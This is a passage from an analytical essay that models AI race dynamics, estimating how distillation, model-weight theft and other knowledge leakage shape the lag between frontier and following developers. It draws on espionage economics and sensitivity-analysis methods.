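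In November 2026, Chinese developers faced two such changes at once. The News International's *US chip curbs and distillation crackdown slow Chinese AI model rollouts* (2026) reported that new American rules on overseas data centres and OpenAI's and Anthropic's stronger blocks on distillation were delaying models such as Z.ai's GLM-5.5. The data-centre rules mainly slow the follower's own progress, h, while the blocks reduce the catch-up rate, φ. As before, we can't separate the two effects from the lag alone.

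A large enough increase in the lag would still be informative about φ. With Raschka's lag of 93 days and a follower that would move at half the leader's speed on its own, φ is 2.0 per year. If the chip rules reduced h to zero but left φ unchanged, the lag would settle at 1/φ, or six months. *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) raises the possibility of a lag of up to nine months. A steady nine-month lag would require a φ of 1.33 or less, which would mean that either leakage had also fallen or the original estimate of φ was too high.

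Fewer releases can also lengthen the measured lag. According to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), Moonshot expects the usual six months between its major releases to become 12 or more if it loses all access to overseas computing. A 12-month interval would raise the average time since a single developer's last release from three months to six, so its average lag would grow by three months even if each new model were as close to the frontier on release day as before.

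Followers also respond to policy. Documents that Reuters reviewed suggest that China is using the output of American models partly to offset the chip restrictions. If so, chip controls could increase leakage through the public interface while slowing the follower's own research. Keeping φ fixed would then overestimate how far the controls set the follower back. But if absorptive capacity depends on the follower's own research, the controls would reduce what the follower can learn, and keeping φ fixed would underestimate their effect.

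Economists also disagree about how leakage affects how much research firms do. Cohen and Levinthal argue that it can encourage research, because a firm has more to gain from being able to absorb its rivals' results. Grünfeld finds that being able to learn through research raises research spending only when the market is small or the learning effect is weak. Otherwise firms spend less, partly because each firm's ability to learn from its rival discourages the rival from doing research. An analyst modeling a policy should therefore try several responses by the follower and avoid averaging lags from before and after the policy as though φ had stayed the same.

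### Why use other industries at all

The range for β from a hundred industries, zero to 0.86, excludes very little, but it could still be much better than a guess based on one or two famous AI cases. AI's record is short, and the available cost comparisons rarely cover the same work on both sides.

An explicit reference group also makes a guess easier to challenge. Suppose an analyst says that copying a frontier model costs less than a quarter as much as developing the original. In the survey, only five of 127 industries had a median answer that low for major unpatented products. AI could be another such industry, perhaps because of distillation, but the analyst has to argue for that. Another analyst can respond that computing costs make copying more expensive, and the two can discuss the size of each effect.

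The group of industries is most useful while the AI evidence is weak. Suppose the ten invented industries predict a cost ratio of 0.65 for AI, with a standard deviation of 0.26, and a direct AI estimate is 0.40, with a standard error of 0.30. Weighting each by 1 divided by its variance gives the group 57% of the weight. The combined estimate is 0.54, with a 95% range of 0.15 to 0.93, compared with −0.19 to 0.99 for the AI estimate alone. If better data cut the standard error of the AI estimate to 0.10, the group's weight would fall to 13% and the combined estimate would be 0.43.

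## Adding theft of model weights to the estimate

A developer that steals a rival's model weights gets a finished model all at once. Imitation studies measure a slower, more expensive process in which rivals learn how a product works and then pay for their own development. If a leader spends 100 units on a model and a thief spends 1 unit stealing it, the cost ratio is 0.01, and the formula for leaking spending gives a β of 0.99. This value is about right for the stolen model but far too high for its successor, because the thief may lack the data, code, skilled staff or computing power to build one.

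Measured lags are no better a guide, because a thief can match the leader the day after the theft and then fall behind again. A race model therefore needs two more parameters for how often thefts happen and how much of the gap each one closes.

### The theft equation

To add thefts to the steady catch-up model, let θ be the average number of successful thefts per year, at random times, and let σ be the share of the gap that each theft closes. Between thefts, the gap G still changes at the rate g − h − φG. Each theft removes σG, so θ thefts a year shrink the mean gap at a rate of θσ times its size. The mean gap settles at

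(g − h)/(φ + θσ)

Suppose, using invented inputs, that the leader makes one year of progress per year (g = 1), the follower would make half that alone (h = 0.5), and φ is 0.5 per year. Without theft, the gap is 1.0 year of leader progress. If thefts happen every two years on average (θ = 0.5) and each closes 80% of the gap (σ = 0.8), the mean gap is 0.5/0.9, or 0.56 years.

The mean gap depends on θ and σ only through their product, θσ. Thefts every six months that each close 20% of the gap would also give 0.56 years, as would a φ of 0.9 with no thefts. The formula assumes that thefts are equally likely at any gap. If a follower tries harder to steal when it is far behind, thefts happen when they close the most distance, so the mean gap is smaller than the formula gives for the same number of thefts.

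### Sudden drops and slow regrowth

In the example, a theft when the gap is one year cuts it to 0.2 years, or about ten weeks. If no other theft follows, the gap grows back to 0.51 years after one year and 0.71 years after two. In the long run, the gap is under three months about 15% of the time and over nine months about 28% of the time.

These swings matter to a leader that wants to pause. If the leader halts when the gap is one year and no more thefts happen, the follower needs about 17 months to catch up. If the leader halts just after a theft, the follower needs a little over four months. A modeller who replaced the thefts with a φ of 0.9 would estimate nine months regardless of when the pause began.

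The long-run mean can also be misleading for a short race. With a θ of 0.5, there is a 37% chance of no theft in two years, in which case a gap that started at one year stays at one year. For a race that might end that soon, simulating the thefts individually is better than including them in φ.

### What a thief can use and what it can build

In a 2024 report for the research organisation RAND, Nevo, Karpur and colleagues describe model weights as the product of large investments in data, algorithms and computing power. An attacker who steals the weights can use them without making those investments, but may still be unable to repeat the work that produced them. A race model should therefore track a follower's gap in usable capability separately from its gap in capacity for further research.

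The theft equation has a single gap, so it treats a stolen model as though the follower had built it. Suppose instead that the follower learns nothing from the theft. In the example, its own research stays a year behind the leader's, and it steals a model that is 0.2 years behind. It uses that model for about ten months, until its own work reaches the same level. The usable gap is then back to a full year, whereas under the theft equation it would be 0.46 years. If such thefts happen every two years on average, the mean usable gap is 0.86 years instead of 0.56.

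A real theft probably falls between these cases. A stolen model can write code and help plan experiments, and the follower can train it further. The simplest way to allow for this is to give the research gap its own, smaller σ. If each theft closes 20% of the research gap, that gap averages 0.83 years.

Epoch AI argues that copying a leader's innovations or training on its models' outputs mainly helps developers with little computing power catch up, and that they could get ahead only by improving algorithms and data faster than the leader. Weight theft seems likely to have the same limit.

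Computing power also limits what a thief can do with a stolen model. According to *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a report from the American think tank CNAS, export controls have left China with a large and growing deficit in computing power. A country with few chips could run fewer copies of a stolen model than the model's owner could. If the race model already counts each side's computing power separately, the analyst shouldn't also reduce σ to account for this shortage.

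The share of the gap that a theft closes also depends on the stolen model's age. Stealing a model four months behind the leader's best closes two-thirds of a 12-month usable gap but only a third of a six-month one. A fixed σ is therefore an approximation, and a modeller who cares about usable capability could instead set the gap after a theft to the stolen model's age.

The gap in usable capability matters more for whether a rival could soon use a dangerous system, while the gap in research capacity matters more for who builds the next one.

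### Theft that the measured lag already includes

A measured lag already reflects any theft that took place before or during the measurement. Suppose the true φ is 0.5 and thefts add 0.4, but an analyst sees only the resulting mean lag of 0.56 years. With h at half the leader's speed, the lag formula gives a φ of 0.9, which includes the thefts. If the analyst then adds a θσ of 0.4, that counts the thefts twice. The total becomes 1.3, and the model predicts a mean gap of 0.38 years, almost a third too small.

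To avoid this double counting, the analyst should subtract θσ from the fitted φ before adding thefts as a separate term. The mean gap then stays the same, but the model includes the sudden drops. The mean should fall only if theft rises above its past rate.

The subtraction also puts an upper limit on past theft, because the φ that remains can't be negative. With Epoch AI's seven-month lag for Chinese models and h at half the leader's speed, the fitted φ is 0.86 per year. If each theft closed 80% of the gap, thefts averaged at most about one a year. If the followers would have made no progress alone, the limit is about two a year.

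This limit covers only thefts that improve the models researchers can test. A government that stole weights for its intelligence services would have no reason to enter them on a public leaderboard. The public lag would not reflect the theft, so subtracting the theft from φ would be a mistake.

### How much distillation contributes

Distillation is probably the largest source of double counting for AI lags, because its results appear in public models. It is also closer to φ than to θ, because a follower with quick access to the leader's new models learns from the leader more or less continuously. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign to distil Claude, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

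In the campaigns it reported in February 2026, Anthropic attributed over 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. It concluded that the apparently rapid advances of such developers depend "in significant part" on American models. SCSP's *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, a think-tank report from October 2026, adds 28.8 million exchanges over about six weeks that spring, which Anthropic attributed to operators affiliated with Alibaba. SCSP describes all these counts as allegations by Anthropic that nobody has independently verified.

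Like Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have reported distillation by Chinese firms, as Toner (2026) noted in testimony to the US Senate. According to Just Security, OpenAI accused DeepSeek employees of getting around its access restrictions. These companies have detailed records of the traffic, but they compete with the firms they accuse.

SiliconANGLE's *Report claims China is distilling U.S. frontier models* (2026) describes a Reuters review of more than 80 Chinese papers and patent applications, which found that several institutions linked to the military had used American models' outputs. This supports the claim that distillation is common but doesn't show how much capability it adds.

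The US government makes the strongest claim about distillation. In *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (September 2026), the NSA, CISA and FBI called distillation the core of six Chinese developers' strategy and said it makes their development significantly faster and cheaper. They also called DeepSeek's $5.6 million training cost misleading because it leaves out the true cost of the distilled data. If they are right, a cost ratio based on that figure already reflects distillation, as the lags do.

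However, some of the advisory's dates are inconsistent. It lists GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but both came out after mid-2025, when R1 was already public. These inconsistencies make the advisory weak evidence about how much any particular model gained, though they don't refute the general accusation.

Other observers think the effect is smaller or varies by developer. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* judges that the reported exchanges would make a negligible difference to DeepSeek's next model, but describes much broader use by Moonshot and MiniMax. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026), a blog post by a practitioner at the AI company Zyphra, argues that distilled data mostly gives a model a starting point, and that the large gains come later, from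 reinforcement learning on tasks with answers a computer can check. Anthropic's account partly undercuts this argument, because it describes developers also using Claude to produce tasks and grades for reinforcement learning.

An article from Fudan University in Shanghai argues that the United States has used the accusations politically, to align its own institutions behind a common agenda. That could be true whether distillation matters a lot or a little.

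The America First Policy Institute's *China's Campaign to Steal and Sabotage American AI* argues that Chinese models' steady lag of a few months fits a cycle of distillation and release better than independent innovation. It suggests that the American lead might be far larger than seven months without distillation. But a steady lag can't distinguish the two explanations, since a country that started later and did its own research equally fast would also stay a steady distance behind. SCSP accepts that Chinese engineers have made real gains and that benchmarks alone can't separate those gains from the effects of distillation.

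In the catch-up model, if distillation supplies a share s of φ and nothing else changes, stopping it multiplies the steady lag by 1/(1 − s). A seven-month lag would become 10.5 months if s were a third and 21 months if s were two-thirds. So the lead would be far larger only if distillation supplied most of the leakage. The increase would be smaller if followers found substitutes. The Zyphra practitioner suspects that Chinese developers could buy similar data from human experts but prefer distillation because it is much cheaper.

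Nobody has measured s, so it seems best to leave distillation as part of the φ fitted to the lag. An analyst needs a separate estimate only to work out what would happen if distillation stopped or grew.

### East German industrial espionage

The best evidence on what a country gains from stealing technology comes from the archives of the Stasi, East Germany's Ministry for State Security. Glitz and Meyersson (2020), in *Industrial Espionage and Productivity*, estimated that East German productivity, relative to West Germany's, would have been 13.3% lower at the end of the Cold War without industrial espionage. Equivalently, espionage made it about 15% higher, the figure given in the American Economic Association's *Stealing trade secrets* (2020).

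The data come from a Stasi database that recorded each piece of information from informants in the West, with its date, source and keywords. Glitz and Meyersson used the keywords to assign 151,627 pieces to 16 industrial sectors. They then compared the amount of information a sector received over three years, relative to its output, with the change in its productivity gap over the next three. They measured total factor productivity, the part of output that the amounts of labour and capital don't explain, and adjusted for patent applications, the size of the existing gap, and lasting differences between sectors.

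The Stasi may have spied hardest in sectors that it expected to fall behind, which would make espionage look less useful than it was. In a working paper with the same title, Glitz and Meyersson (2017) addressed this by using only the variation that came from informants already in place in 1970, or from informants who stopped reporting. Both methods gave larger effects than the main estimate, but the differences weren't statistically significant. They also checked 18 other developed countries, which did not receive the Stasi's information, and found no similar effect overall.

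The size of the estimate is less certain than its direction. According to the 2017 paper, the productivity gap, which was 189% in 1989, would have been 6.3 percentage points larger without espionage. According to another working-paper version, it would have been 9.5% larger. On a logarithmic scale, the estimated effect more than doubled, from 0.06 in the 2017 paper to 0.14 in the published version.

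In the theft equation, removing theft multiplies the mean gap by 1 + θσ/φ. The 2017 paper put the logarithmic gap at 1.06 in 1989. Without espionage, that gap would have been 6% larger if the effect was 0.06, and 13% larger if it was 0.14. If the gap had settled by 1989, θσ was therefore between 6% and 13% of φ, compared with 80% in the invented AI example.

The 2017 paper also contains something like the half-life that AI researchers lack. In its main specification, 59% of an unusual productivity gap disappeared within three years, which corresponds to a φ of 0.30 per year. That would put θσ at roughly 0.02 to 0.04 per year. This φ is probably too high, because errors in measuring productivity make some gaps look unusual temporarily, and those gaps then seem to close.

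Even so, the study can't separate θ from σ. The Stasi received about 8,600 pieces of information a year, and its evaluators rated only 2.8% of the graded pieces very valuable. If that share held for all the pieces and only the very valuable ones helped, there were about 240 useful thefts a year, or 15 per sector, and each closed 0.1% to 0.3% of the gap. A stolen document about a chip factory is therefore a poor model for a stolen AI system, which could close most of the usable gap in one event.

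The study's findings about who benefits are more useful. In the 2017 estimates, a given amount of information had 12 times as much effect where East Germany was closest to the West as where it was furthest behind, and the latter effect wasn't statistically significant. Glitz and Meyersson suggest that engineers closer to the frontier were better able to apply what they received. This is a reason to give a close rival a higher σ for research capacity than a distant one. Closeness matters less for usable capability, since running a stolen model takes much less skill than building its successor.

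Espionage also reduced East Germany's own patenting. The historian Kristie Macrakis argued that the programme ultimately failed because secrecy clashed with the openness that science needs and resources went into stealing technology instead of developing it. Glitz and Meyersson found the same crowding-out but judged the programme a success overall. In a race model, h may therefore fall when θ rises. If the follower's own speed in the AI example fell from 0.5 to 0.4 because of the thefts, the mean gap would be 0.67 years instead of 0.56, which would undo a quarter of the thefts' effect.

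### Losses to the victim

Kao and Tadepalli (2026), in *Economic Espionage and Innovation Restrictions*, studied how theft affects its victims, using 164 publicly disclosed incidents of espionage against American firms between 1995 and 2024. The revenue and research spending of successfully targeted firms fell by about 40% within five years. There was no such fall at firms where the espionage failed, for example because the authorities arrested an employee before the secrets were handed over.

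American exports in the targeted sectors fell by 40% over ten years, but Kao and Tadepalli found no evidence that China gained international market share as a result. The thief may gain much less than the victim loses, so the 40% fall isn't an estimate of σ.

Their findings suggest that theft could slow the leader. Under Gan's assumption that a quarter of the research compute gives half the speed, a 40% cut in research would reduce g by 23%. In the AI example, that would shrink the mean gap from 0.56 to about 0.3 years, roughly the same proportional cut as the thefts cause directly. But frontier AI may be an exception. Revenue losses were concentrated in industries that spend relatively little on research, where a stolen technology stays valuable for longer. And a government that uses a stolen model only for its own purposes takes few customers from the developer.

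Kao and Tadepalli also found little sign that firms share less knowledge after espionage. The firms didn't cut back on patenting with foreign inventors or on hiring Chinese graduates with advanced technical degrees. This somewhat supports leaving φ unchanged after a theft, although an AI developer that lost its most valuable model might react more strongly than these firms did.

### How often thefts happen

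The rate θ is the number of attempts per year multiplied by the chance that an attempt succeeds. Two attempts a year with a 25% chance each give the θ of 0.5 in the example. RAND's report is mainly relevant to the chance of success. Irregular, the security company whose chief executive co-wrote the report, summarizes it in *Securing AI Model Weights*. According to the summary, the report identifies 38 distinct ways to attack and estimates how feasible each is for different attackers, from opportunistic criminals to well-resourced states. The report also defines five levels of security that a developer could reach.

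How often a state steals models depends on more than whether it can. A state that could steal a model might choose not to, because it fears retaliation or can get enough through distillation. It might also try repeatedly until it succeeds. An analyst can use feasibility estimates to judge whether better security would lower θ, but not to set its starting value.

Counts of known cases don't supply it either. The 164 incidents average between five and six a year across all American firms, and they include failed attempts. To convert this count into a rate for one AI developer, an analyst would need to know how many firms faced a similar threat and what share of thefts became public. Kao and Tadepalli quote a 2011 report in which the security firm McAfee claimed that most victims seldom discover the intrusion or its effects.

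Finding no thefts would not narrow the estimate of θ much, even if detection were good. If a developer had found no theft of its weights in four years and would have noticed every theft, the 95% upper limit on θ would be 3/4, or 0.75 per year. The limit would rise to 2.25 per year if the developer would have noticed only a third of thefts. With the other inputs from the example, the mean gap could then be anything from 0.22 years to the full year.

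None of this evidence gives a defensible frequency for the theft of frontier weights, so any single value of θ in a race model is an assumption. The analyst can still calculate how often theft would have to succeed to matter. The mean gap halves when θσ equals φ. With a φ of 0.5 and a σ of 0.8, that takes one successful theft every 19 months.

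## Setting ranges and testing whether the conclusions hold

Theft is an extreme case, but the evidence doesn't support a single value for any leakage parameter. The analyst needs to set a range for each one and test whether the race model's conclusions hold across that range.

### What makes a range wide

A range for the catch-up rate φ should allow for errors in measuring the lag, real differences between cases, and unmeasured inputs to the conversion.

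A published confidence interval covers only part of the uncertainty in a measured lag. Epoch AI's 8-point gap between open and closed models has a 90% interval of 7 to 11 points, or 6.0 to 9.4 months at Epoch AI's estimated frontier pace of 14 points a year. The interval reflects uncertainty in the scores, but a biased method can push every lag in the same direction. *How far behind are open models?* describes several such biases in its own data, which cover about 110 occasions when an open model first passed a score that a closed model had already reached. The first model to pass a threshold often does so partly by luck. Benchmarks usually test more closed models than open ones, so luck may make the closed models' dates too early and the lag look too long. The lag would also look too long if outside companies hosted open models incorrectly. Developers who tune open models to public benchmarks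 make it look too short.

The analyst can represent variation between cases with the range of Epoch AI's daily lags for Chinese models, from four to 14 months. The daily lags aren't independent cases, since each is almost the same as the previous day's. The range already includes the chance errors in individual lags, so any further allowance should cover only errors that shift all the lags together. One possible source of such errors is Epoch's rule for treating two models as level, which moved its average lag for open models from four months to six.

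The largest uncertainty comes from the follower's independent progress, which changes φ fivefold between zero and four-fifths of the leader's speed.

To combine the three, it helps to express each as a factor above and below its middle value. The matching rule gives a factor of 1.22, variation between cases 1.87, and independent progress 2.24. With all three at their middle values, φ is 0.72 per year. If all three are at their extremes together, φ could be anywhere from 0.14 to 3.7. That is unlikely if they are independent, in which case the analyst can combine the logarithms of the factors:

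√(0.20² + 0.63² + 0.80²) = 1.04

This corresponds to a factor of 2.8 and a range of about 0.25 to 2.0 per year. Settling the matching rule would barely narrow the range. Knowing how much progress the follower makes independently would cut the factor to 1.9, so more research on that would help most.

The range should cover more than one conversion formula only if the race model doesn't determine which one to use. Including a formula that doesn't fit the model would widen the range for no reason.

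A range based on one benchmark can also be too narrow. *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026* (Dborin, June 2026) fitted a line to the open-model lag on one Artificial Analysis index and extended it to zero, which gave the date in the title. Dborin didn't take the forecast seriously, because the average lag across 18 benchmarks had stayed almost flat at just under five months. On December 3, Raschka put the best open model 93 days behind on a related index.

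### When to take the average

Suppose lags of 3 and 15 months are equally likely and the follower makes no progress of its own. The corresponding catch-up rates are 4 and 0.8 per year, so the mean rate is 2.4. Averaging the lags first gives 9 months, or 0.75 years, and a rate of only 1.33. The results differ because a lag six months shorter than average raises the rate by more than a lag six months longer lowers it.

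The size of the error depends on how spread out the lags are. For the five release lags in Raschka's comparison, which run from 64 to 175 days, the mean rate is 3.9 per year and the rate from the mean lag is 3.4. A useful approximation is

mean rate ≈ (1 / mean lag) × (1 + CV²)

where CV is the standard deviation of the lags divided by their mean. It works well for the five releases, where CV² is 0.15, but gives only 1.9 for the lags of three and 15 months.

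Converting the lags to rates before averaging is right if both lags are possible, for example because they belong to two different rivals. If they are two noisy measurements of one rival's lag, with errors that average out to zero, the analyst should average them before converting. The best estimate of the lag is then nine months, and converting the measurements separately would bias the rate upward.

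Running the model at the correct mean rate can still give the wrong average result. If the leader has halted, the share of the gap left after a year is e^(−φ), which is 2% at a rate of 4 and 45% at a rate of 0.8, for an average of 23%. Running the model once at the mean rate of 2.4 gives 9%. A rate of 1.33 is a worse estimate of the mean, but it happens to give 26%, which is much closer. It is safer to convert each lag to a rate, run the model at each rate, and then average the results. The analyst should also report the 2% and 45% results, since neither is close to the average.

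### Finding where a conclusion changes

An analyst doesn't need a precise estimate when the conclusion depends only on whether the parameter is above or below some threshold. In d'Aspremont and Jacquemin's model, a threshold of this kind determines whether your own research becomes more or less worthwhile when a rival does more.

In their model, firm 1 sells a quantity

(a − 2c₁ + c₂) / 3b

where c₁ and c₂ are the two firms' unit costs, and a and b describe demand. Firm 1 sells more when its own cost falls and less when its rival's cost falls, and its own cost counts double. If firm 2's research achieves one more unit of cost reduction, c₂ falls by 1 and c₁ falls by β through leakage. The expression in brackets changes by 2β − 1. Doing the same for firm 1's own research, which lowers c₁ by 1 and c₂ by β, gives 2 − β. Firm 1's profit is therefore

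[(a − A) + (2 − β)x₁ + (2β − 1)x₂]² / 9b − γx₁²/2

The gain from a little more research by firm 1 is the derivative of this with respect to x₁. Each unit of firm 2's research changes that gain by

2(2 − β)(2β − 1) / 9b

Since β is at most 1, 2 − β is always positive, so the sign depends only on 2β − 1. When β is below 0.5, the rival's research mostly makes the rival a stronger competitor, which discourages firm 1 from doing research. Above 0.5, the leak lowers firm 1's cost enough to encourage firm 1 to do research.

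Results leak in this model, so the matching conversion is k = (1 − β)², and a β of 0.5 corresponds to a k of 0.25. Using β = 1 − k, which assumes that spending leaks, would wrongly put the threshold at k = 0.5.

The wrong formula reverses the prediction for any cost ratio between 0.25 and 0.5. At 0.40, it gives a β of 0.60, which implies that a rival's research encourages one's own, while the right formula gives 0.37, which implies that it discourages it. At Mansfield's average of 0.65, both formulas put β well below the threshold, so the mistake wouldn't change the conclusion. Very few of the industries that Levin and colleagues surveyed had a ratio below 0.25 for major products, so under the right formula most of the evidence from manufacturing also puts β below the threshold.

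That comparison assumes a follower as capable as the leader. If the follower, working alone, would have spent u times as much as the leader, the threshold is u/4. For a follower that would have needed twice the leader's spending, the threshold is indeed 0.5, though for a different reason.

Each conclusion needs its own test, even within one model. D'Aspremont and Jacquemin also compared competing firms with firms that coordinate both their research and their sales. The coordinating firms do more research if β is above 0.41, which corresponds to a cost ratio below 0.35. D'Aspremont and Jacquemin originally published the wrong formula for this comparison and drew the wrong conclusion for small spillovers, which they corrected in an erratum two years later. Recomputing a published threshold takes a few lines of algebra and seems worthwhile.

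Some conclusions depend more on the version of the model than on the value of β. *R&D with spillovers* compares a monopoly with two competing or cooperating firms. The monopoly always does more research and earns more profit if spending leaks, but the two firms sometimes do better on both counts if results leak.

### Adding leakage to a model of safety

To extend the model of Armstrong and colleagues, the analyst can cut the leader's lead from Δ to (1 − λ)Δ, as described earlier. The leader's safety level is then

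(1 − λ)Δ / e

up to a maximum of 1. As an illustration with invented inputs, take a lead Δ of 0.6 and an enmity e of 0.8. Without leakage, the safety level is 0.75 and the risk of disaster is 25%.

Suppose the evidence on leakage is a cost ratio of 0.65. An analyst who treats the 35% saving as the share of the lead that leaked gets a safety level of 0.49. The logarithmic conversion gives a λ of 0.62 for a follower that has done a tenth of the leader's work, which lowers the safety level to 0.29. The same measurement therefore gives a disaster risk of 51% or 71%, depending on the conversion.

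The second figure depends on capability growing with the logarithm of effort, an assumption that Armstrong and colleagues don't make. If a tenfold lead in effort is worth 0.6 units of capability, doubling the effort is worth 0.18 units. The conversion also assumes that the follower receives the leak before doing the rest of the work.

The next table shows the safety level for other cost ratios. The lead stays at 0.6, and r is the follower's prior effort divided by the leader's.

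| Cost ratio k | Naive λ = 1 − k | Logarithmic, r = 0.1 | Logarithmic, r = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.08 |
| 0.65 | 0.49 | 0.29 | 0.17 |
| 0.90 | 0.68 | 0.54 | 0.36 |

A policymaker might want to know whether disaster is more likely than not. With these inputs, it is when λ is above one third. This corresponds to a cost ratio below 0.87 under the logarithmic conversion with an r of 0.1, and below 0.67 under the naive conversion. At a ratio of 0.75, disaster is therefore more likely than not under the logarithmic conversion, but less likely than not under the naive one.

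Leakage can also be compared with other dangers in the same model. If teams draw their capabilities at random between 0 and 1, all of them know the results, and enmity is 1, the average risk with n teams is

1 − (1 − λ)/(n + 1)

For two teams without leakage, this is 67%. A λ of 0.25 raises it to 75%, the same as adding a third team would.

The extension assumes that the leader knows about the leak. In the example with a λ of 0.62, suppose the leader still believes its lead is 0.6 and chooses a safety level of 0.75. The follower, now only 0.23 behind, can win by cutting its safety to just under 0.52. The risk of disaster is then about 48%, lower than the 71% when the leader knows, but the leader loses the race. An analyst who adds leakage to a model like this has to decide who knows about it.

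### Moving inputs one at a time or together

Most analysts test a model by changing one input while holding the others at their central values, which can miss risks that appear only when several inputs change together. Suppose that in the example the lead is between 0.45 and 0.75, enmity is between 0.2 and 0.4, and λ is between 0.1 and 0.5. At the central values of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.3, the leader takes no risk. Moving any one input to either end of its range leaves the risk at zero, so the race looks safe in all six tests. But if the lead is 0.45, enmity is 0.4 and λ is 0.5, the risk is 44%.

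*How to Avoid a Perfunctory Sensitivity Analysis* (Saltelli and Annoni, 2010) proves geometrically that changing one input at a time tests few of the possible combinations. *Why So Many Published Sensitivity Analyses Are False* (Saltelli, Aleksankina and colleagues, 2017) repeats the proof. With three inputs, the possible combinations fill a cube. Tests that move one input at a time from the centre stay within the largest sphere that fits inside the cube, and that sphere has about half the cube's volume. With ten inputs, the equivalent sphere has only 0.25% of the volume. The tests cover even less than this, because they visit only a few lines through the sphere.

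The alternative is joint simulation, in which the analyst draws a random value for every input, runs the model, and repeats this thousands of times. If all values in the three ranges are equally likely, about 14% of combinations carry some risk of disaster, and the average risk is about 2%. Saltelli and colleagues call measuring how uncertain the result is "uncertainty analysis", and use "sensitivity analysis" only for finding out which inputs cause that uncertainty. Economists often use "sensitivity analysis" for both.

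Sobol indices measure that responsibility. The first-order index of an input is

variance of the average result, given that input / total variance of the result

An input's first-order index is the share of the variance in the model's output that would disappear, on average, if the analyst learned the input's true value. The total-order index also includes variance from the input's interactions with other inputs, where the effect of one depends on the value of another.

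In a small example, the lead is fixed at 0.45, λ is either 0.1 or 0.5, and enmity is either 0.2 or 0.4, with each combination equally likely. The risk is 44% if both are high and zero otherwise. The average risk is therefore zero when λ is 0.1 and 22% when it is 0.5. The variance of those two averages is one third of the total variance in risk, so the first-order index of λ is 1/3. Enmity has the same index by symmetry. The remaining third comes from their interaction, which makes both total-order indices 2/3. Changing one input at a time from the low values would show no effect for either.

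The indices depend on the ranges, so an input looks unimportant if the analyst gives it a range that is too narrow. They also measure how much each input contributes to variance, which may not be what matters. If a decision depends on whether the risk exceeds 10%, the analyst can calculate the indices for that yes-or-no result instead.

When one measurement ties several inputs together, a joint simulation should not draw them all separately. With a seven-month lag, for example, φ ranges from 0.34 per year if the follower's independent speed is four-fifths of the leader's to 1.71 if it is zero. Drawing φ and the independent speed separately would include combinations that don't fit the data. The lowest φ with no independent progress gives a lag of 35 months, and the highest φ with the highest speed gives a lag of six weeks. The analyst should draw the lag and the independent speed, and calculate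 φ from them.

*What do I make of your Latinorum?* (2012), a paper on auditing models, recommends a single analysis of the whole chain of evidence, with the choice of scenario as an input. For leakage, the chain runs from the raw measurement to the race model's conclusion. The starting effort r in the table of safety levels, for instance, should vary along with the cost ratio. To also compare leaking spending with leaking results, the analyst has to switch both the conversion and the race model's equation in each random draw.

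Testing one input at a time has advantages. The analyst knows exactly what caused any change, and the method works well if the model is linear. Saltelli and colleagues add that modellers trust their central values and that a model is more likely to crash when many inputs change at once. They see the crashes as useful, because varying inputs together nearly always reveals errors in the code. They also cite the econometrician Edward Leamer, who suspected that people avoid such joint tests because an honest range can be embarrassingly wide. In its January 2009 guidance, quoted in Tarantola (2010), the European Commission told analysts to examine how key parameters interact as well as how each affects the result. A race model with a handful of equations runs in a fraction of a second, so computing time is rarely a good reason to avoid varying inputs together.

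### Probabilities, bounds and robust choices

Joint simulation needs a probability distribution for each input, and the data often don't supply one. The economist Charles Manski has argued for decades that researchers in this position should report bounds. Manski (2026) pointed out that large samples eliminate statistical imprecision but not the problems of weak data and poor understanding. For example, another hundred measurements of the lag wouldn't show how fast a follower would move without leakage.

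Manski's Law of Decreasing Credibility holds that conclusions become less credible as the assumptions behind them become stronger. Adding assumptions narrows the range for φ but gives critics more to dispute. With a seven-month lag, if the analyst assumes only that the follower would be no faster than the leader without leakage, φ is between 0 and 1.71 per year. Assuming that the follower would reach at most four-fifths of the leader's speed without leakage raises the lower bound to 0.34. Assuming that leakage supplies at least half of the follower's progress raises it to 0.86.

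Wide bounds on a parameter can still give a useful bound on the answer. In the steady catch-up model, a leader that halts with a lead of L stays ahead for

L × ln(g/h) / (1 − h/g)

where h/g is the follower's independent speed relative to the leader's. With a seven-month lead, this is 14 months if h/g is 0.2, 9.7 months if it is 0.5 and 7.8 months if it is 0.8. It is never less than seven months while h is below g. A leader could therefore pause for six months without knowing φ at all, provided the model is right and the lead really is seven months. A nine-month pause is safe only if h/g is below about 0.59.

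Unlike bounds, a distribution shows how likely that is, which a leader choosing between a nine-month pause and none may reasonably want to know. It also lets the analyst give little weight to extreme combinations, whereas bounds treat every value inside them alike. But the probability can depend on an arbitrary choice of distribution. Suppose the analyst knows only that h/g is between 0.2 and 1. If all values of h/g in that range are equally likely, the chance that a nine-month pause is safe is 49%. The same range means that the leader is between one and five times as fast as the follower, and it would be just as natural to treat all those multiples as equally likely. The chance is then 83%.

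Manski observes that some scientists are comfortable with bounds, but many, especially in economic policy analysis, prefer to report a single number. In *Econometrics for credible policy choice under uncertainty*, Manski objects to using such numbers to find a supposedly optimal policy, because the policy can be no more credible than the estimates behind it.

Robust decision methods look for an option that does tolerably well across the range, so they don't require a single best estimate. They need a way to score outcomes. The next example uses invented scores, in which a pause scores 1 point per month if the leader is still ahead at the end and zero if the follower overtakes.

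| Length of pause | Score if h/g = 0.8 | Score if h/g = 0.5 | Score if h/g = 0.2 | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 6 | 6 | 6 | 8 |
| 9 months | 0 | 9 | 9 | 6 |
| 14 months | 0 | 0 | 14 | 9 |

Regret is the difference between an option's score and the best score available in the same column. A leader that wants the highest worst-case score would choose six months, while one that wants to minimize its largest regret would choose nine. If the three columns are equally likely, six and nine months have the same average score. The choice also depends on the scores themselves. If the leader gives being overtaken a score below −2, six months also minimizes the largest regret.

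Starting with bounds seems sensible because they need the fewest assumptions and are sometimes enough to settle the question. If the decision changes within the bounds, the analyst can try several distributions and report how much the answer changes. Robust methods are most useful when experts can't agree on a distribution and one kind of mistake is much worse than the other, as may well be true of losing a race for powerful AI. Their results still depend on which cases the analyst includes.

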